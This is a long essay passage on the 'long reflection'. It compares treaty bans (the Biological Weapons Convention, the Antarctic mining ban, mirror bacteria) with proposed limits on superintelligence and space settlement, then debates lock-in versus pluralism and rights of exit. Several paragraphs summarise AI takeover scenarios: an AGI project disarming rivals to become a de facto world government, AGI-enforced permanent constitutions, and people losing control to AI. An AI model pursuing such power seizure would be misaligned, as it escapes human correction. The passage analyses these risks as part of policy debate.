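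The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is harder to enforce. It bars members from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The convention has no inspectors, and a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

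The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, greatly expanded its secret weapons programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove much until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiations over an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has none. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes in recent years.

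The Biological Weapons Convention still did some good. Most countries never built biological weapons, and no government now defends having them. The Soviet Union got away with violating the convention for almost two decades, and the convention could survive this because, as far as anyone knows, the Soviets never used the weapons in war. If a single violation had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the ban would have failed the first time someone cheated.

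The Antarctic mining ban has the best record of the three, as nobody has opened a mine there. In 1988 governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to join it. In 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty adopted a protocol in Madrid that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998. Any of the treaty's voting members can send observers to inspect any station at any time.

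An Antarctic mine would be easy to see and very expensive to run, and the same minerals are available in places that aren't under two kilometres of ice. The mining ban's weak point is its exception for science. In 2024 a committee of British MPs heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys of the Antarctic seabed looked like prospecting for oil, although Russia describes them as research. From 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review the protocol. The ban continues after that date unless the members agree to replace it, though people sometimes describe 2048 as its expiry date.

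These treaties show that states can maintain a ban for decades without a world government. But none of them covers an act that could let one violator settle everyone else's future, as some people fear creating mirror-image bacteria could.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

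In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) called for nobody to create mirror bacteria. The group comprised 38 scientists from ten countries, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but concluded that somebody could remove this safeguard fairly easily once the organism existed.

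Adamala and colleagues also thought people would lose little by not making mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away.

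Others quickly took up the call. At a 2025 biotechnology conference commemorating the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life. According to Think Global Health, they allowed an exception if future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

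In July 2026 the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) went further and prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The prohibition is in a footnote to a much broader ban on research that makes biological agents more dangerous. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

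This is a serious threat to a university laboratory but a much smaller one to a privately funded company, which the government could stop only if Congress passed a law. Even at universities, detection is uncertain. Scientists must state in writing whether their projects fall under the ban, and a federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If audits were the only way to catch a false answer, *d* would be at most 0.25, and the penalty would deter lying only if it exceeded four times what the scientist gained by it. Colleagues who report violations would make detection more likely.

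Governments cannot rely on catching violators of a mirror life ban afterwards. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that there are few reliable early signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and work with China on joint restraint. A government can reasonably make this promise because a mirror bacterium would probably harm its makers as much as anyone else.

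The proposed ban already covers steps leading up to the act itself, because one violation could be enough. Adamala and colleagues want to stop people from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that the red line might be making a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. Other participants thought there might still be large technical obstacles between making a mirror ribosome and making a living mirror cell.

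In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues proposed points at which scientists working on precursor technologies for mirror life would stop and deliberate before going further. A physical scientist at RAND, an American policy research institute, replied in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that people who want to cause a catastrophe would not take part in the deliberation. The scientist argued that such people cannot currently do all the foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". The scientist therefore wanted to rule out enough research to keep mirror life out of their reach, even if some of that research would be useful.

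The firebreak widens the ban but leaves it far narrower than a general pause. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for drugs and research, and they want most work on synthetic cells to continue. A ban on one irreversible act can therefore cover the last few steps before it without expanding indefinitely, provided that scientists can find a point where useful work ends and dangerous work begins.

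### Superintelligence and spreading through the galaxy

Ord most clearly wants to delay building superintelligence and spreading through the galaxy. The table compares these two choices with the four existing cases.

| Act | Easy to see? | Who could do it now? | What people give up | Could one breach defeat the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming territory in space | Yes | A few states | Little so far | No |
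| Making biological weapons | No | Many states | Disputed | Usually not |
| Mining Antarctica | Yes | A few states and companies | Little so far | No |
| Creating mirror bacteria | No | Nobody | Little | Yes |
| Building superintelligence | Partly | Perhaps nobody yet, though a few developers are closest | A great deal | Possibly |
| Spreading through the galaxy | Depends on the size of the craft | Nobody | A great deal, but mostly much later | Possibly |

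Superintelligence is hard to ban mainly because people want it. Chemists could still make nearly all the useful products of mirror bacteria by other means if the bacteria were banned, but the narrower AI tools that Ord would permit could replace only part of what a superintelligence could do. As with nuclear weapons, a government that suspected a rival of building a superintelligence would also fear falling permanently behind, so it would find it much harder to promise the unilateral restraint that Kalra and colleagues recommend for mirror life.

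Building superintelligence is also a less discrete act. A bacterium either reproduces or it doesn't, whereas developers improve AI systems by degrees and may learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. An authority could instead limit the computation used in training, because training requires large data centres that inspectors can find. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so the authority would have to keep lowering the limit and would restrict more and more projects that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

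Settling other stars looks easier to control, at least at first. Nobody can do it yet, and few living voters would be disappointed if politicians gave it up. A large ship would also be conspicuous because of the energy it needs. Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating a thousand-tonne ship to 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 4.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules, or about 140 years of output from a large one-gigawatt power station.

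But the settlers might not need a large ship if a one-kilogram probe could build copies of itself from the material it found. At 10 per cent of the speed of light, the probe's kinetic energy would be about 4.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules, which the same power station could supply in about five days. Nobody knows whether such a probe is possible. If it is, the ban would eventually apply to an act that many groups could commit and that would be hard to detect, like making biological weapons. An authority would have great difficulty catching a probe after launch, though it could still punish the people who launched it.

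The Outer Space Treaty would do little to stop people from settling and claiming other star systems. It bars states from claiming other worlds but lets them travel there, and its members are responsible only for their own activities and those of their nationals. Settlers around another star could declare independence and then claim territory. A ban on leaving the solar system would have a clear boundary, but it would need an exception for scientific probes, several of which have already left or are leaving. As in Antarctica, someone would have to decide which expeditions were really scientific.

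The treaties' records are also short compared with the centuries Ord has in mind, since the oldest of them dates from 1967.

### Who decides what goes on the list?

To decide whether to ban an act as irreversible, people have to judge both whether anyone could undo it and whether it would be bad enough to forbid. For mirror bacteria, the dispute is almost entirely about the science. At the National Academies workshop, participants disagreed about whether the organisms could survive in nature and how immune systems would respond. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a separate workshop of 125 participants, who were also divided over whether mirror life was an attractive platform for medicine or a line nobody should cross. But scientists can settle many of the open questions safely, for example by testing how animals' immune systems react to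 single mirror proteins. Almost everyone can also recognize that a worldwide epidemic would be bad without relying on a theory of value.

Settling the galaxy is different because people who agreed that it was irreversible could still disagree about whether it was a disaster or humanity's greatest achievement. As with Stocker's example of world government, somebody has to give at least a provisional answer to that question before the reflection begins. Defenders can reply that a delay only treats the question as open, which is fair for the first few centuries, but people who think settlement is urgent will see the delay itself as a decision against them.

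Several bodies could draw up the list of banned acts. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised by United Nations University, suggests that a global forum could define the red lines for mirror life. Gérard Escher, a senior adviser to GESDA, argued at a 2026 panel in Geneva for clear, narrow lines over sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

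A ban on named acts can cover only dangers that someone has already noticed. A University of Minnesota geneticist who had worked towards mirror cells wrote in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* that modern scientists each work on one small part of a problem. The geneticist also did biosafety work, but missed the danger of mirror bacteria until others presented the ecological and medical evidence. The geneticist thought the system had worked, but that scientists had been lucky to catch the problem in time. A list drawn up ten years earlier would probably have left out mirror bacteria.

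The US government responded to this problem by moving, in its words, from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Officials now ask whether an experiment could produce one of seven kinds of outcome, such as making an agent spread more easily, and whether this could have "significant negative societal consequences", not just whether the experiment involves a named pathogen. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the policy for recognising that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do.

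The risk-based standard also covers far more than the danger that justified the ban on mirror life. The harms in the policy's definition include trade losses affecting an important farm product, which could be serious for farmers but would hardly lock in humanity's future. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports infectious disease experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If so, the policy could block research that would help people survive the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

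Popper gives a reason to prefer the list despite its gaps. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he argued that governments should, wherever possible, act through a known legal framework rather than give officials the power to act as they think necessary, because citizens can understand the framework in advance and change it after seeing how it works. When officials use discretion, it is harder to tell whether a bad result came from the rule or from the person applying it. Citizens could dispute a ban on creating mirror bacteria much more easily than a ban on whatever officials think might lock in the future.

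A list of banned acts will miss some dangers, while a general standard will forbid many harmless acts. The best compromise for an open society is probably a short list that people can extend quickly. A body of scientists from many fields would look for acts to add but could not ban anything itself, and legislators would have to defend each new ban in public. The list would not protect anyone from a danger that nobody had noticed, but a general standard would not reliably do so either, because officials would have to notice the danger before they could apply the standard to it.

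### Changes that no list would name

Hanson's objection, that small choices can add up to irreversible change, is hardest to answer when there is no identifiable final step to ban, as with the gradual exhaustion of a shared resource. Creating mirror life also takes several stages, but scientists can name the last one.

Suppose space companies extract a billionth of the solar system's useful material in the first year, and the amount grows by 3 per cent annually. They would use all of it in about 580 years, with half going in the last 23 years or so. For most of the preceding centuries, the annual total would look trivial. No company would ever have claimed a planet, and no single extraction would have been irreversible in any important sense. Yet whoever owned the material at the end would have shaped humanity's future about as much as the first settlers MacAskill worries about.

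Governments could respond by limiting the total amount that companies may take. Such a limit would be broader than a ban on one act but narrower than a general pause, because it would require measuring only one quantity. Gradual changes in beliefs, habits or family life are harder to measure, and an authority that tried to stop them all would have to be the kind of authority Hanson feared.

One could instead reverse the rule and permit only changes that nearly everyone accepts. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that people could begin with such changes, like ending poverty, and avoid pursuing any one set of values too hard. This is sensible advice, but enforcing it as a rule would be close to a general pause, because every disputed change would have to wait. For most of history, that would have included abolishing slavery. The commenter also proposed replacing factory-farmed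 meat with plant-based meat that tastes just as good, but was unsure whether this had wide enough agreement.

A short list of banned acts can prevent some sudden forms of lock-in, but not every gradual one. This limit matters less because gradual change leaves people time to object, provided they still have a free press, elections and courts. For slow changes, defenders of the long reflection would do better to protect those institutions than to add more bans.

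## Whether the alternative is open pluralism or a race to lock-in

A ban or a pause is worth having only if it improves on what would happen without it. Defenders of the long reflection expect a race that somebody eventually wins permanently, while critics expect rivals to keep competing and learning from one another, as they have for thousands of years. In the model of pauses and pluralism, they disagree about *r*, the chance that somebody locks in the future before others have found their mistakes.

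### The case for a race

The failure of past attempts at permanent rule seems to favour the critics. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel. Nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. He thinks the things that have kept history changing may soon stop.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the released version of the paper MacAskill cited in 2022. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and his co-authors list what has destabilised governments in the past and argue that AGI could remove each cause. The table combines their list with MacAskill's, which is similar.

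| Past source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years | A world government, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | Much longer lives, or AI systems that never age |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Reaching the point where people have invented everything important |
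| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Machines that do the soldiers' work and stay loyal |

The evidence for the second row is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality alone would not extend their rule by much.

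MacAskill's main example is a dominant power that wants its constitution to last forever. The power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, then gives it control over the army and police. The power also stores copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally restarts the original to check whether later versions have changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

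Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If people can choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they build, each generation might copy its own. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, well-meaning parents could end that progress by choosing their children's values. People might also alter their own minds. For example, a believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, perhaps because their community expected it.

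The winner also doesn't need permanent power at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in could therefore become irreversible well before anyone had the technology to rule forever.

MacAskill also expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead, because AI that improves AI could make progress faster than exponential. If two rivals both double their capability every year and one is six months ahead, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the other. Now suppose instead that each rival's capability is 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years left until its capability would become infinite, and that the follower would reach that point six months after the leader. When the leader has a year left, it is 1.5 times as capable as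 the follower. With a tenth of a year left it is 6 times as capable, and with a hundredth, 51 times. No real technology could follow that curve to the end, but following it for a short time might be enough to decide the race.

In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill estimates over a one-in-three chance that an explosion in AI capability starts within ten years. Humanity could survive it and still lock in its future. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially influence the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk, including through how values, institutions and power become locked in.

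Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lasting institutions will be feasible, not that anyone will probably build them. They are especially confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more. They are least sure whether an AI system could keep learning without its values changing.

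### Error correction that preserves errors

*AGI and Lock-in* uses "error correction" in the engineering sense of keeping a copy identical to the original. Suppose each copy of a stored instruction has a 1 per cent chance of damage, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of reading the instruction wrongly is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Adding more copies can make the chance as small as needed, using modest extra resources.

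Finnveden and colleagues extend this idea from data to values. If an AI system learns something new and starts to disagree with its original version, its institution can treat the disagreement as damage and reset the system. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its systems away from arguments that might cause it, or halt philosophy altogether. Even incoherent values might then survive, because nobody would be allowed to examine them.

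The engineer's method is nearly the opposite of what Popper wanted. It assumes that the original was right, so it would preserve a mistake about slavery as well as it would a bill of rights. A critical rationalist would treat a disagreement with the original as possible evidence that the original was wrong.

But people could also use the method to protect Popper's kind of correction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved kinds of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Defenders of the long reflection want something like this. However, somebody has to write the list of approved changes first, and the institution would preserve any mistake in the list too.

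Their definition of lock-in does not separate these uses. They count a feature of the world as locked in once an event has greatly reduced uncertainty about that feature's long-run future. They admit that this covers both a society that rashly makes its current best guess permanent and one that has thought for so long that it probably won't change its mind, though it still could. Popper would have no reason to object to the second society. A forecast that the future will become predictable is therefore weaker evidence for *r* than it looks.

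### A race that nobody wins

Competition might also destroy the competitors. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

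Bostrom's main example starts from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if doing so brought them great harm. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

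The hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a forbidden act, and they have no reliable way to solve the worst problems between them. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

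The danger comes from governments as well as individuals. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, sensible governments that all preferred peace might still attack. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device round the neck that sends video and sound to computers, which check for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

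Bostrom does not recommend this overall. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and leaves most of the objections to others. He does warn, and Popper would have agreed, that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that one captured by a bad ideology might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way.

His argument is awkward for pluralists. They value having many independent people with different aims because someone is then likely to notice what everyone else has missed, but if a black ball exists, each of those people might also use it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and stressed the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

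### The case for open competition

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, makes the pluralist case in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. He opposes a world government because he thinks competing governments correct one another. He is not a nationalist, and supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders.

They do this partly by competing for investment and workers, which gives them a reason to copy policies that succeed elsewhere. They also do it by example. Somin thinks the West's example played an important part in the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, and that new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire others in Latin America. Rivals can also use force, as the Allies did against Nazi Germany.

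Popper's argument about knowledge supports this. Someone who has lived under only one system finds it hard to tell which of its failures are avoidable. East Germans could compare their economy with the one they saw on West German television. Under a world government, nobody could make such a comparison.

Somin also thinks a good world government might not stay good. If it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he puts the chance of this happening within a century at 37 per cent. That is actually the chance of it not happening. The correct figure is about 63 per cent, so he understates the risk. Free neighbours may help to undo a dictatorship in one country, but a world dictatorship would have none.

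A limited mandate might not prevent this either. Somin points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have grown despite federal constitutions, often using crises as an excuse. He expects strong global bodies to grow similarly until they are effectively world states. Ord's "bare minimum" of international constraints would face this pressure to expand for centuries.

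Robin Hanson observes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that most areas of life have either several competing units or a single organisation in charge. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that the two age differently. Industries with many firms keep improving, but individual firms grow more slowly as they get older. Large software systems become harder to change with each modification, until programmers replace them. Empires also seem to rise and fall. When a firm or an empire decays, others can take its place, but if a world government decayed, nothing would be left to replace it. Hanson leaves open whether today's global institutions are prone to this decay.

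In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about the opposite. He doubts that a world government of any existing kind would last long, but thinks one might work under futarchy, where people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If such a government aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it could be very good at stopping rivals from emerging, even as humanity shrank towards extinction.

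Hanson's two worries partly offset each other, since a government that decays cannot also rule forever. Both still favour pluralism, because a weak world government would eventually fail everyone at once, and a strong one with the wrong goal would be impossible to replace.

### How far rivalry protects anyone

Rivals have often brought down one another's regimes, but they have not always restored what those regimes destroyed. MacAskill describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, even though medieval Europe had many competing rulers. Competition between European powers also did not save many indigenous peoples. Bostrom notes that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight overseas were close to a black ball for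 them.

A second reply is that the risk of lock-in builds up under pluralism, just as it does during a long pause. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if the yearly chance of entering a permanent state is fixed, society will eventually enter one. At 1 in 1,000 a year, this becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. Pluralists therefore need the yearly chance to keep falling, and Somin's essay gives no reason why it would.

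Rivalry itself could be locked in. MacAskill considers a future in which defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone else. If star systems were that easy to defend, he would be right to fear that the first space settlers would keep their advantage. There would be many independent powers, as pluralists want, but none could overthrow a neighbouring tyranny. Somin's other mechanism, the example of freer neighbours, might still work unless the tyrant had designed subjects who could not be tempted by it.

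A strong objection from critics is that an authority able to prevent lock-in could also cause it. To stay in power, the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach. An authority that prevented anyone from building superintelligence or leaving the solar system would already be doing much of this.

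It is less clear whether a coordinating power is the most likely route to lock-in, because a single power could arise without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note with tentative conclusions, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government by default. If its AI quickly became superintelligent, the project might be able to disarm every other army and stop anyone else from catching up. It could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

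Both sides fear a power that nobody can check. Critics expect it to come from an agreement to prevent lock-in, while defenders expect it to come from one party winning the race. If technology changes slowly, the critics seem right, because rivals have usually had time to catch up with a leader or combine against it. But they might not have time in an AI explosion as fast as the one MacAskill describes, which would make the defenders' fear more urgent.

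### Slowing down without a ruler

Rivals might instead agree to slow down while keeping their own governments and monitoring one another. Somin cites two precedents in an essay for the Cato Institute. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 greatly reduced the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization has lowered trade barriers while placing only modest limits on its members' sovereignty. Somin thinks such agreements are easiest when a few major powers can solve most of the problem, because each knows the agreement will probably fail if it cheats. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word for a decade, an agreement among three has an 86 per cent chance of lasting that long, and an agreement among ten has a 60 per cent chance.

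Bostrom is less hopeful. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Agreements take time to negotiate, and one country may change its mind while the others are persuading a holdout. With some technologies, people might have only hours or days to put a defence in place after learning of the danger. However, only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom partly credits to treaties, and none has used one in war since 1945.

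Whether an agreement can hold depends on what each party would gain by cheating and how soon the others would find out. Let *H* be the value to one rival of both holding back, *W* the value of winning, and *R* the value of a race that resumes because the other side discovered the cheating in time. If *p* is the chance of discovery, holding back is better when:

*H* > (1 − *p*)*W* + *pR*

Suppose *H* is 60 and *W* is 100. If a resumed race would be so dangerous that it is worth only 20, *p* has to exceed 0.5. If it is worth 50, *p* has to exceed 0.8. These values are invented, but they illustrate why rivals who both fear a race can manage with much weaker inspections, and why an agreement may fail if only one of them fears it.

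Voluntary pacing of AI is an early attempt at such restraint. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges might raise *p* if rivals learn what the evaluators find, but they do not limit anyone's speed. Coordinating the pace still depends on companies and governments that are competing with one another.

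AI could also help to enforce agreements. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. Neither country would need a ruler above it. But if the AI enforced the treaty forever, the two countries would have locked it in themselves, and their later citizens could not correct it. MacAskill notes that such treaties need not be indefinite. The *AGI and World Government* note similarly favours an explicitly interim arrangement, which its members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

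An agreement with an expiry date fits Popper's view better than either a world authority or an unrestrained race. Several independent governments remain and can learn from one another, and they must defend the restrictions again at each renewal. But a country that secretly prepares to race can plan to start when the agreement expires.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

How the gap between the leading AI developers changes matters more than its size. If followers keep catching up, competition is renewing itself, as it does in Hanson's industries. If the gap widens each year even though the followers are also speeding up, progress looks more like the 1/*t* curve, and a race with one winner becomes more likely.

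Political scientists could also study governments that automate their policing. If automation removes the threat of rebellion, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, these governments should lose power to coups and revolts less often than similar governments that still depend on people. If they fall just as often, past failed attempts at permanent rule would be a better guide to the future than the lock-in papers suggest.

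Researchers could test the uncertain step in *AGI and Lock-in* by giving many copies of an AI system the same goal, letting them learn different things for a long time, and measuring how far their behaviour diverges. If nobody could correct the divergence, deliberate lock-in would be harder. Pluralists would still have reason to worry, because Finnveden and colleagues warn that people who kept building more capable AI without solving this problem could permanently lose control to the AI.

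Assessing Bostrom's hypothesis means comparing how many people could cause a catastrophe with how quickly defences can respond. If making a dangerous virus becomes cheaper while vaccines still take months, pluralism is becoming more dangerous. The best test of an agreement would be whether it held when a member clearly stood to gain by breaking it.

The survival of competition is much weaker evidence that the pluralists are right. If the chance of lock-in were 1 in 1,000 each year, a century would pass without it about 90 per cent of the time, and pluralists would seem to have been right. A single lock-in would prove them wrong, but by then nobody could reverse it.

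## Rights to leave or opt out during the reflection

Competing governments correct one another partly because people can move between them, as Somin argues. A long reflection could keep some of that benefit by letting people move between societies while the ban on irreversible acts applied everywhere. It is much less clear that anyone could have a right to opt out of the ban.

### What departures do

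In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how firms, states and other organisations recover once they start to decline. Unhappy members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for changes, which he called voice. Loyalty matters because it keeps some of them around long enough to use voice.

About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The departures were good evidence that something was wrong, because people rarely give up a home and a job just to make a point, whereas officials could dismiss a complaint as the work of troublemakers. The departures also limited what the government could demand, because it could not run its hospitals if too many doctors went west.

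Exit can also preserve a way of life that a ruler has forbidden. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants escaped and kept their churches going in Prussia, England and the Dutch Republic. If one king had ruled all of Europe, they would have had nowhere nearby to go.

Hirschman did not think more exit was always better. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even after lorries began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Something similar could happen in a long reflection if everyone who doubted a community's beliefs moved away and the believers stopped hearing objections.

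Hirschman later explained that he had written much of the book to persuade economists that voice matters. He thought it should complement exit and occasionally replace it. Exit and voice worked together in East Germany in 1989, when thousands of people left through Hungary while crowds in Leipzig demanded reform, some chanting that they were staying.

### Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago

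In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of utopia on the right to leave. He thought people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he added that even if one ideal pattern existed, it was "enormously unlikely" that anybody could design it in advance. He proposed a libertarian framework in which people form whatever communities they like, including non-libertarian ones, and leave those that disappoint them.

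Nozick contrasted design devices, which construct a society from a plan, with filter devices, which eliminate the bad candidates from among many. In his framework, people filter communities by trying them, then leaving or changing them. This resembles Popper's trial and error, except that a community can fail because its members leave, even if no one wins an argument or a vote.

In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader explains that Nozick's communities have to be stable, meaning that none of their members can imagine another stable community they would rather join. A stable community is a utopia for its members in the sense that they regard it as the best available by their own standards.

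Bader points out that this inference holds only if nobody forces people to stay and moving itself involves no loss. Suppose a woman values life in her community at 50 and life in another at 70, but the move itself would involve a loss equivalent to 30. She stays, and her community looks just as stable as one whose members love it. Departures can therefore reveal that a society has failed, but if nobody leaves, that may only be because leaving is too hard.

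Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), describes a free society as a group of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts him with Will Kymlicka, who values toleration because it serves individual autonomy. Kymlicka would not tolerate a community that restricted its members' religious freedom or denied girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle, so he would tolerate such a community, out of respect for conscience and to keep the peace, as long as its members could leave.

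### When the right to leave is empty

A girl who has never been to school can hardly use her right to leave her community if she has no money, speaks only its language, and knows nothing about how other people live. Fagan (2018), in *The challenge of cultural diversity*, credits Kukathas with making the right of exit famous but argues that its value is limited. Kukathas (2013), in the abstract of *Exit, freedom and gender*, also accepts that the right depends on the group a person is leaving, the society she would enter, and her own status.

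Nozick saw the difficulty in the case of children. He wanted them to learn what other communities they could join, but recognised that their own community might think it important to keep this from them.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka imagined an enormous archipelago where people had plenty of other places to live, according to Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004). He thought that if some of them still chose a strict hierarchy, anyone who respected their choices should accept their society as legitimate. When people lack good alternatives, we can infer little about whether they consent from the fact that they stay.

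Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises Kukathas's objection that a state which guaranteed exit would have to collect taxes to pay for those alternatives, and that communities which produce little surplus might not survive the taxes. The state would also have to decide what the right requires, which might include whether a community must teach its children a second language or return property that a departing member contributed. Kukathas concludes that anarchy would suit Nozick's framework better than a minimal state.

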